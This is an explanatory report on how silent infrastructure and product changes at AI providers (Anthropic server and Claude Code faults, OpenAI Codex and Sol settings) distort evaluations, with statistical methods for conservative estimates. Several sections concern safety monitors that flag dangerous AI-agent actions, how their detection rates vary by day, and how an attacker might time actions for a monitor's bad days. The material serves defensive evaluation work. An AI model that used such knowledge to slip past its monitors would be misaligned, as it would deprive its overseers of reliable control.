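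In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and deleted the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

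Anthropic found that this happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. This fault could do much more damage than the batching effects in the laboratory tests, which swapped tokens that were nearly tied, because it could discard the best token altogether.

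Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The exact search may include slightly different tokens near the cutoff, so scores after the repair may not be perfectly comparable with those from before August.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found that user complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. Even with full access to the servers, it could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 or establish whether that model had been affected, but it undid the change there as a precaution.

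### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before the incident, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried them on a small group of users first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, a reason that applies to any multi-call pipeline. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the company had no clear way to connect a rise in complaints to a recent change.

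The original routing fault would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. If each task takes one call and 0.8% of calls are misrouted, the pass rate can fall by at most 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions, as in the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting that loss would take about 55 repetitions of the whole benchmark before the fault and 55 after it.

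The limit of 0.8 points doesn't hold for long agent runs. If each run made 50 independently routed calls, 33% of runs would include a misrouted call, compared with 0.8% under perfectly sticky routing. The number of pipeline runs the fault affected therefore can't be determined from the published share of misrouted requests alone.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters because a test on a separate server can't detect when the production router sends requests to the wrong place.

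InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who doubted that evaluations were the right remedy and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A unit test comparing the approximate search with an exact one could reveal a missing token in a single case, whereas an evaluation might need thousands of runs. But the fault depended on the surrounding operations, so a small test could have passed while the production system failed. A unit test of the sampling code would also have missed the routing fault.

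### What Anthropic says about load

In the postmortem, Anthropic states that it will "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In the September 9 status notice, it makes the narrower claim that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand or other factors.

Both statements are consistent with the three faults if read as descriptions of Anthropic's policy. The worst hour of the routing fault fell on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, when office demand was probably low. But evaluators also need to know whether load can affect quality by accident, and this episode shows two ways it can. A load-balancing change made the routing fault much worse, and the share of misrouted requests differed from hour to hour. The token-selection fault depended on batch size, which generally changes with traffic. Anthropic does not report whether that fault was more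 common at busy times.

Load can also limit how much people can use a model. According to The Deep View, Anthropic made session limits run out faster on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, which an Anthropic engineer expected to affect about 7% of users. If an evaluation uses a subscription and stops at the limit, it will miss the tasks at the end of its list more often during those hours, although the answers it does collect will be no worse.

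### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025, more users began to complain about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's usage and main product figures showed no immediate sign of a problem, but the company assigned engineers to investigate one possible cause after another for a week. Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found several smaller problems but no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

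The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found that some older machines did slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using them. The team doesn't say how much worse they did, but the finding is direct evidence from a production service that the same model can perform differently depending on which machine receives the request. The team also modeled how the hourly rate at which users kept using Codex varied with time of day, hardware, software version and other factors. It found some support for the hardware effect and mentions no effect of time of day. However, people can keep using a product for many reasons, so this rate is a weak measure of quality.

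A bug in the sampling code made Codex switch languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance in the evaluations also fell as Codex summarized a session's history more often, and a growing share of sessions used this feature. This could have lowered average quality, although the team found that session length had stayed fairly steady. An evaluator who repeated a fixed set of short tasks would not have seen this drop in performance.

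The investigation also shows how many settings lie between a user and the model. To simplify the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. It also found that OpenAI's API had started adding two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. The team concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance, but a customer could not have seen them.

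### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The next Anthropic episode, which did not involve the servers, was six weeks of complaints about the quality of Claude Code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its products caused the complaints.

| Change | In effect | Models | Who would notice |
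|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anyone who had not chosen an effort level |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially anyone using the new prompt |

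In the first change, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users saw a dialog box about the new default, and most kept it. Anthropic restored the higher default after complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied that a shortage of computing power caused the reduction.

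Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with this case because the model itself stayed the same, but the company knowingly accepted slightly worse results from the product to make it faster. An evaluator could have avoided the change by setting the effort level explicitly. Doing so may matter even for two tests on the same day, because Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote as bcherny that Anthropic would try a default of high effort for Teams and Enterprise customers. Two people with different subscriptions could then unknowingly test the same model at different settings.

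The second change was meant to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, since the server would no longer have it cached. Instead, a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code deleted even the reasoning for the current task. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

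This fault harmed only long sessions with many calls and a pause, and most benchmarks don't include pauses. A pipeline that waits more than an hour for a person's approval might have triggered it. Anthropic does not report how much worse the results became. The loss could be large, since OpenAI roughly tripled a score in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment by keeping earlier reasoning and summarizing long histories. However, puzzle games may depend on memory more than coding does.

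Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, which changed how Claude Code displayed its thinking, prevented the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug in version 2.1.101, but an evaluator who had stayed on an affected version of Claude Code to keep results comparable could still have had it.

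The third change added length limits to the system prompt, allowing at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in the final answer. Anthropic had tested the limits for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one showed that the limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

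The 3% may overstate the typical loss, because Anthropic reports it for only one of the evaluations in the broader set. The company also doesn't say how many runs it made or whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the original score. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models are closely related and were run on the same evaluation.

The timing could have misled anyone who tested only once or twice. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three changes affected users with an up-to-date program. A test on April 13 would have looked normal next to one from February, although the average for the weeks between could have been lower. The brevity instruction also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing Opus 4.6 before April 16 with Opus 4.7 just afterward would have mixed the effects of a new model and a new prompt.

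Anthropic confirmed that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected. Tests that call the API directly, including the detectors that send one-token requests, would therefore have missed the changes. All three changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so a pipeline built on it could have been affected even if nobody involved used Claude Code.

### Hidden reasoning settings at OpenAI, July 2026

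Shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, users of Codex and ChatGPT Work complained about how much the flagship model, Sol, was thinking and how quickly it used up their allowance. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi quotes a user who wrote that OpenAI had "severely degraded" Sol's thinking budgets since release day, as well as a reply by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, the "Tibo" of the earlier Codex report.

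Sottiaux confirmed that OpenAI had changed the model's reasoning efforts, known internally as "juice values", in some experiments and had since reversed the changes. The company was trying to find out why people's allowances were running out faster than intended. He did not give the old or new values, the dates, the number of users affected or the effect on answer quality. His message was for Codex and ChatGPT Work users, so it doesn't show that API requests changed too.

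The blogger behind thezvi adds that Sol ran one thinking level above its setting for the first few days, and that readers may need to adjust early benchmark scores. If so, some of the apparent decline was a return to the advertised setting. An evaluator who tested Sol in its first days and again a week later could have seen a drop either way. In Sol's system card, OpenAI plots performance across several effort levels instead of giving a single score. An evaluator who has measured such a curve can estimate how much a one-level shift would change the result.

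Sottiaux mentioned two other changes that could affect long tasks. OpenAI had raised Sol's context limit (the amount of text it can work with at once) to 372,000 tokens and then temporarily lowered it to 272,000. With a lower limit, Codex must summarize a long history sooner, and the 2025 investigation had found that repeated summaries reduce performance. Sol was also using multiple agents slightly more often than intended at the "high" and "extra high" effort levels, which OpenAI planned to correct. The number of agents working on a request in a multi-call pipeline could therefore change even if the user's settings stayed the same.

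### Which faults become public

Users played a large part in uncovering these problems. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and the Codex team sorted through more than 100 reports a day. Providers therefore probably learn more often about faults with obvious symptoms. Anthropic's servers inserted Thai and Chinese characters into responses, and Codex switched to Korean. People notice symptoms like these even when they are rare. They might never notice a fault that made 1% more answers wrong if those answers still read as ordinary English.

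Better evaluations have not solved this problem yet. Anthropic promised more sensitive ones in September 2025, but in March 2026 it again found that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in Claude Code, not in the servers as before, but users again found them first.

The published reports are strong evidence about causes, particularly where the company reproduced a fault or measured the effect of removing it. They can't show how often faults occur, because nobody outside the companies knows how many remained undetected or unpublished. They are also a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Anthropic published the share of requests affected by the routing fault, but not how much worse the answers were. It published the loss caused by the brevity instruction on one evaluation, and neither figure for its other four faults and changes.

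### Routine improvements under the same model name

Providers also change their servers when nothing has gone wrong. On July 12, 2026, Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol more efficient, with the "exact impact to be quantified and shared" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI was thus rolling out the changes before it published their effects.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published on July 29, describes the work in more detail. The company routes each request first by location, free capacity and chip type, then by load, input length and what the servers have cached. It uses Sol to analyze traffic and keep adjusting these rules. Routing by input length can save a lot of computing power, but this kind of routing failed at Anthropic in 2025.

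Sol also rewrote the kernels that do the model's arithmetic. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving by 20%. New kernels can add numbers in a different order, so even correct ones can change the text of an answer. OpenAI uses a tool to help validate them, but its post gives no accuracy figures from before and after the change.

Another change improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. It uses a small model to propose several tokens, which the main model checks together instead of producing them one by one. The standard version of this method preserves the main model's probabilities, apart from rounding. Like any speedup, it can still raise the score on a test with a time limit.

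OpenAI also tunes batching and memory use to prompt length, answer length and other features of the traffic. Longer prompts may therefore move an evaluation to a different server configuration as well as making the task harder.

Providers can make any of these improvements without changing the model's name, and most may have no measurable effect on accuracy. Even so, OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that the comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and "may vary slightly" from the figures it published before.

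## How to design an evaluation whose estimate stays conservative

Evaluators can't stop a provider from changing its servers under the same model name, but they can report a conservative estimate, one that does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Whether it is safer to estimate too high or too low depends on the decision the estimate will inform, so the evaluator has to choose before the first run.

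### Choosing the safe side

When a pipeline monitors an AI agent and flags dangerous actions, the conservative estimate of its detection rate is the lower end of the plausible range, because a company that overestimates the rate will rely on the monitor too much. When an evaluation measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the conservative estimate is the upper end, because the more harmful mistake is to believe that a model can't do something it can.

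The direction also determines how to count runs that time out. If 1,600 of 2,000 runs succeed, 340 fail and 60 time out, the pass rate is 80% with timeouts as failures and 83% with timeouts as successes. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every timeout as a wrong answer. That rule is conservative for a monitor, since a warning that comes too late is useless. For a dangerous ability, it could underestimate the risk, because an attacker may be willing to wait. Rerunning those 60 tasks without a time limit would be better than either rule.

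Refusals raise the same problem, because a model that declines a hacking task may still be able to do it. A test of ability shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of inability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to document whether the model's safeguards were on. It also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and recommends comparing early results with published scores. A degraded server makes a monitor look worse than it is, which is fairly harmless, but it can also make a dangerous model look safe.

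Retries also affect which estimate is conservative. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. The researchers call the higher figure an optimistic bound, but it would be the conservative estimate if the tasks were cyberattacks and the attacker could try five times.

### Adding up the sources of error

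Educational researchers have long had a similar problem with essay tests, where a student's score depends on the question, the grader and the day. They use generalizability theory, which *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains in two steps. A G study estimates how much variance each source contributes. A D study then predicts the error of any planned test by dividing each variance by the number of questions, graders or other conditions it averages over. In Brennan's invented example, scores depend more on the question than on the grader, so adding questions reduces the error faster than adding graders.

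The same rule works for a pipeline. If an evaluator runs each of $I$ fixed tasks $R$ times on each of $T$ occasions, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{bo}^2}{IT} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{ITR}$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the occasion variance, which all tasks share, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task on the same occasion. The middle term, $\sigma_{bo}^2$, is the task-by-occasion variance, which arises when an occasion affects some tasks more than others. For example, a slow API one afternoon might cause timeouts on only a few long tasks.

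If the tasks stand for a wider population of similar tasks, the evaluator must add a fourth term, $\sigma_b^2/I$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the tasks' pass rates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of tasks benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't say which one a margin of error refers to can make it too narrow or too wide. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each with two prompts. When they treated all runs of a model as independent, the margin was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for those 99.

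The usual variance formulas for language model evaluations have no term for the occasion, such as the day the evaluation is run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance into differences between questions and differences between runs, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, and advises evaluators to ask each question several times and average the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory and adds the prompt wording, the temperature and the choice of grading model. In its applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Its model also has no term for the day, although the paper notes that researchers running classical D studies choose the number of occasions along with the number of graders and questions.

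### The same 2,000 runs on one day or ten

For example, a monitor might have a pass rate of 0.80 on 200 fixed tasks. The variance between runs of the same task is 0.08, the true pass rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the task-by-occasion variance is zero. The evaluator can do at most 2,000 runs.

If all 2,000 runs happen on one day, the day contributes 0.0004 to the variance and the runs contribute 0.08/2,000 = 0.00004, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Running each task once a day for ten days takes the same number of API calls but reduces the day's contribution to 0.00004, which lowers the standard error to 0.9 points.

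The table shows one-sided 95% lower bounds for four ways to schedule the runs. The bounds use Student's t distribution, which widens the margin when the evaluator estimates the variation from only a few days.

| Days | Runs of each task per day | Standard error | Lower bound for the long-run mean | Lower bound for the true rate on one future day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 points | Impossible to estimate | Impossible to estimate |
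| 2 | 5 | 1.5 points | 0.702 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 points | 0.777 | 0.751 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 points | 0.784 | 0.760 |

Running an evaluation on only two days is barely useful, because a single difference between two daily scores gives very little information about how much scores vary from day to day. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formulas based on the normal distribution are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. A similar problem arises when an evaluation covers only a few days, and adding more runs on those days does not make up for it.

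To get the standard error, the evaluator takes the standard deviation of the ten daily scores (2.8 points in the example) and divides it by $\sqrt{10}$. This follows the advice in Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* to cluster standard errors on the unit of randomization, such as a passage that several questions share. Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. In a test of a hosted model, questions asked on the same day also form a cluster.

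If the 200 tasks are a sample from a wider population, the fourth term adds 0.08/200 = 0.0004 to the variance, and the standard error over ten days rises from 0.9 to 2.2 points. Adding tasks reduces that term, but adding days doesn't.

### Why one day is not enough

Testing on only one day is an example of what Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "the problem of one". When the data contain only one condition of a source of variation, such as a single day, the analysis treats that condition as fixed and understates the error.

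Brennan stresses that repeating a study doesn't help if every repetition has the same flaw. His example is a testing company that claims its essay scoring is reliable because pairs of graders agree in many studies, each with a single essay question. None of the studies shows how much a student's score would change with a different question. Similarly, if ten evaluations each compare two models on a single day, none of their margins of error includes the variation between days.

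He also suggests that people who can't change the main test run a smaller auxiliary study with at least two conditions. A company that has one day to evaluate a new release could estimate the day-to-day variance from regular tests of the previous release. If those tests gave a standard deviation of 2 points, the lower bound from 2,000 runs on a single day would be about 0.765. This bound depends on the assumption that the new release varies as much as the old one, but it is much better than one that leaves out day-to-day variance.

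*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, used three runs per combination because a design with only one "cannot compute its own noise floor". In the ten-day plan, one run of each task per day is enough for both lower bounds, but it can't separate run variance from task-by-occasion variance. Repeating a few dozen tasks within the same day would show whether bad days affect particular tasks.

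### The long-run mean and a single future day

The two lower bounds in the last row of the table, 0.784 and 0.760, answer different questions. The first is a confidence bound for the monitor's average over many days. The second is a prediction bound, which also has to allow for how far one particular day may fall from that average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{future day} - \hat p) = \sigma_o^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$$

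In the example, this variance is 0.0004 + 0.00008, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 0.9. As test days are added, the confidence bound approaches 0.80, but the prediction bound never rises above 0.767 because results vary from day to day.

A company that wants to know how many dangerous actions its monitor will miss in a year needs the first bound, because good and bad days will average out. If the monitor has to guard one important operation next Tuesday, the company needs the second bound. Neither bound is low enough to promise that the monitor will stay above it every day. Over 30 days, the worst day's true rate would typically be about 0.76, so a bound of 0.760 would fail in roughly half of months. An attacker who can tell when the service is performing badly, for example from slow responses, can wait for a bad day.

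For a dangerous ability with the same figures, the bounds lie equally far above the average, at 0.816 and 0.840.

The 0.760 figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much of the 2.8-point standard deviation in daily scores comes from real change and how much from noise in the runs. Ten days are too few to estimate this well, since the scores are compatible with a true day-to-day standard deviation anywhere from zero to almost 5 points. A more cautious evaluator can use 0.746, the lower bound for the next day's measured score on the same 200 tasks. This bound can be calculated from the ten daily scores alone, and the true rate is less likely than the measured score to fall below it.

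### Planning and running the tests

The evaluator should write down the rules before collecting data, a practice called preregistration. The International Network describes it as documenting and approving the experiments in advance. For a hosted pipeline, the plan should state the decision, which side is conservative, the number of days, and how timeouts, refusals and provider errors will be treated. Someone who chooses the timeout rule after seeing the results can move the score several points in whichever direction they prefer.

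The test should cover whole weeks, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend. Ten consecutive days include three days of the week twice and the other four once, so fourteen days are better. Each day, the harness should run the tasks in a new random order, spread over the hours when people will use the system. If the longest tasks always ran last, an evening slowdown would look like a weakness on long tasks.

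Neighboring days may also share the same fault. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 lasted for weeks, and scores from ten days in the middle of it would have looked stable. If daily deviations from the mean had a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, halving with each further day, the true standard error in the example would be about 1.2 points instead of 0.9. This correlation would be hard to detect from the ten daily scores. Spreading the test days over a month or two reduces the problem without requiring more API calls.

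An evaluator comparing two systems should interleave them by running both on the same task within minutes of each other, in random order. Testing one on Monday and the other on Thursday adds day-to-day variation with a standard deviation of 2.8 points to the difference between their scores. Interleaving cancels out anything that affects both systems equally. Brennan similarly distinguishes absolute error, which matters for a score on its own, from relative error, which matters for a ranking and is usually smaller.

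Pairing also removes part of the variation caused by differences between tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third. But pairing won't cancel the effect of a slow hour at one provider if the other system runs elsewhere. Two systems that run at the same moment may also compete for the same rate limit, so alternating them is safer.

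### What to record

A total score does little to explain a drop. The International Network tells evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, including the grader's, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. To help explain changes over time, the harness should also timestamp every call and record the following for each.

| Record | What a change may mean |
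|---|---|
| Model name in the response | An alias points to a newer model, or a substitute model answered |
| Response time | The service is slower, so more runs will time out |
| Retries and error codes | An outage or a rate limit |
| Input tokens | The provider added text, or something shortened the history |
| Output tokens, including reasoning where the API reports them | The model thinks or writes more or less than before |
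| Number and type of sub-tasks | The planner divides the work differently |

These records let the evaluator recalculate a result without new calls. For instance, the evaluator can use the duration of every run to estimate how many more runs would have timed out if each call had taken 20% longer.

To find out whether a different plan caused a different result, the evaluator has to control the plan in some of the runs, because they can't tell from the logs. They can save several of the planner's plans for each task and run each one several times. The variance between the plans' average results on the same task, after subtracting the noise from the runs, is the variance that comes from task division. One plan per task isn't enough, because that plan might be unusually good or bad.

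Saved plans also help explain why a score changes over time. If the score falls in runs where the planner writes a new plan but not in runs with saved plans, the planner is the likely cause. If both scores fall, the cause is probably in the workers, the checker or the service as a whole. An evaluator can't make this comparison where the provider runs the planner, as in OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

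Small probes, such as the one-token requests described earlier, should run throughout the test. If a probe shows a lasting change on day six of the ten-day test, the evaluator should report the periods before and after the change separately and extend the test, because only the later results apply to the current service. Dropping the worse period without disclosing it would make the estimate less conservative.

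### Taking the worst day as the estimate

Reporting the lowest daily score for simplicity or safety is a problem because that score depends on how many days the evaluator tested. The table shows the expected lowest score for the monitor in the example, with 200 runs a day, and for an otherwise identical monitor whose true rate never changes.

| Test days | Expected lowest score, true rate varies by 2 points | Expected lowest score, true rate constant |
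|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| 30 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| 100 | 0.729 | 0.750 |

Each added day is another chance of a low score, so the minimum daily score can only stay the same or fall. Even a stable monitor appears to get worse as testing continues. A developer who wants a high detection rate would have a reason to test on as few days as possible, and no one could compare two monitors tested for different lengths of time. Smaller daily tests also produce lower minimums, because their scores are noisier.

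The minimum's one good use is as a lower bound for the next day's score. If days are interchangeable, so that no day is more likely than another to be the worst, the next day's score has a chance of at most $1/(T+1)$ of falling below the lowest of $T$ earlier scores. With 19 earlier days, that chance is at most one in 20, so the lowest score is a 95% prediction bound for the next one. This bound doesn't require a normal distribution, which is an advantage if most days are alike and a few are terrible. But the evaluator has to choose the 19 days in advance and report the number of days with the result.

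A low score can also have a known cause. If there was an outage on the worst day, the evaluator should report how the pipeline performed during the outage and how often outages occur. A user who would wait for the service to return needs a different figure from one whose monitor must work all the time.

### Changes after the last test day

All of these bounds assume that the future will resemble the test period, so none of them covers a change the provider makes afterward. Leshin and colleagues point out that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after a silent change. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a NIST report from March 2026, describes a growing need to monitor systems in use, in addition to testing them beforehand.

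A record without changes is weaker evidence than it seems. If the probability of a change in any week is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ weeks is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 12 weeks without a change, the weekly probability of one could still be as high as about 25%, or 22% by the exact formula. At 22%, the chance of at least one change in the next four weeks would be 63%. To be confident that the chance of a change before a result expires is below 10%, the evaluator could keep the result for only about one week per 28 weeks without a change, so a year without one would justify less than two weeks.

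The calculation uses data from only one endpoint. It also assumes that the detector catches every change and that the weekly probability stays constant, though that probability may vary with a provider's release schedule. The earlier log probability study found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in a little over four months, or roughly 1% per endpoint per week. At that rate, the chance of a change would stay below 10% for ten weeks. The rate may be too low for a particular provider, and most of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Still, an expiry date between two and ten weeks after the test seems reasonable if the evaluator also watches for signs of change until then.

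Some events should lead to a new test at once, whatever the expiry date:

- The provider announces a new version, or the API returns a different model name.
- A probe reports a lasting change.
- Response times, retries or token counts leave the range that the evaluator saw during the test.
- Someone updates the harness, a tool, the system prompt or the grader.
- Users report a new kind of failure that other people can reproduce.

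A full new test isn't always necessary. If only response times have changed, the logged durations may be enough to estimate the effect. If the grader has been updated, the evaluator can regrade saved transcripts.

Repeating the task evaluation every week also helps, but it isn't sensitive enough to replace the probes. In the example, one new round of the 200 tasks would detect a five-point drop only about half the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each week.

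After a change, people will keep using the old figure until the new test is finished, and an extra margin can allow for a drop in performance during that time. There is no formula for the size of the margin, and little published evidence to guide it. A margin of three points would have covered the 3% loss from Anthropic's instruction to write less, and would reduce the single-day bound from 0.760 to 0.730. It would not have covered a fault like the loss of earlier reasoning between calls, which can lower performance far more in some tasks. The triggers have to detect large faults, with a fallback such as human review while the monitor's performance is unknown.

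### What caution costs

Spreading 2,000 runs over ten days costs no more in API fees than making them all on one day, but it delays the result, and each day may need some setup and supervision. If a day costs $c_d$ and a run costs $c_r$, the most economical number of runs per day is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\, c_d}{\sigma_o^2\, c_r}}$$

This has the same form as a rule that Zhou and colleagues use to weigh new problems against repeated runs. With the variances in the example, 200 runs a day is best if an extra day uses as much of the budget as 200 runs. If a script starts the tests automatically and an extra day uses almost none of the budget, fewer runs on more days are better.

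Repeating the same tasks more times soon stops helping. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's margin for new problems by only 14%. In Messing's safety evaluation, using three grading models and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design he considered cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%. He recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of variance before spending the main budget. An evaluator with little money should first spread out the runs they can afford and keep complete logs, since both are nearly free.

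A more basic objection is that adding a separate safety margin for every source of error makes an estimate useless. If a score of 0.80 has five independent sources of error, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, subtracting a 95% margin for each one takes off 16.4 points and gives 0.636. But independent errors rarely all inflate the score at once. Their combined standard deviation is $2\sqrt{5}$, or 4.5 points, so a 95% bound requires subtracting only 7.4 points, which gives 0.726. The 0.636 estimate would be too high only about once in 8,500 cases.

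Too much caution also does harm. A company may pay people to repeat work that its monitor does well, or hold back a harmless model. If the upper bound for every model's hacking ability is close to 100%, the evaluation can't distinguish the dangerous models from the others. Messing's method can also be too cautious. His intervals allow for new grading models, so if the evaluator always uses the same panel, the intervals contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

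The objection no longer holds if the errors occur together. If one overloaded server slows the planner, the workers and the checker at the same time, their losses add up, and the full 16.4 points may be right. The evaluator usually doesn't know how correlated the errors are. Measuring the whole pipeline on many days avoids having to guess, because each daily score already includes the effect of any correlation. Multiplying separate lower bounds for each call still involves a guess, because the product is correct only if all the calls are at their worst together.

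Listing each deduction separately in the published result also helps. For the monitor in the example, the evaluator could report a detection rate of 80% on 200 fixed tasks over ten days, with timeouts counted as misses. The report would also give the lower bounds of 78.4% for the long-run mean and about 76% for a single day, a further three-point margin for later changes, an expiry date, and the events that would invalidate the result sooner. If the company requires at least 75% on any given day, the monitor passes without the margin and fails with it. The company can then decide whether it trusts its probes enough to drop the three-point margin or should add human review.
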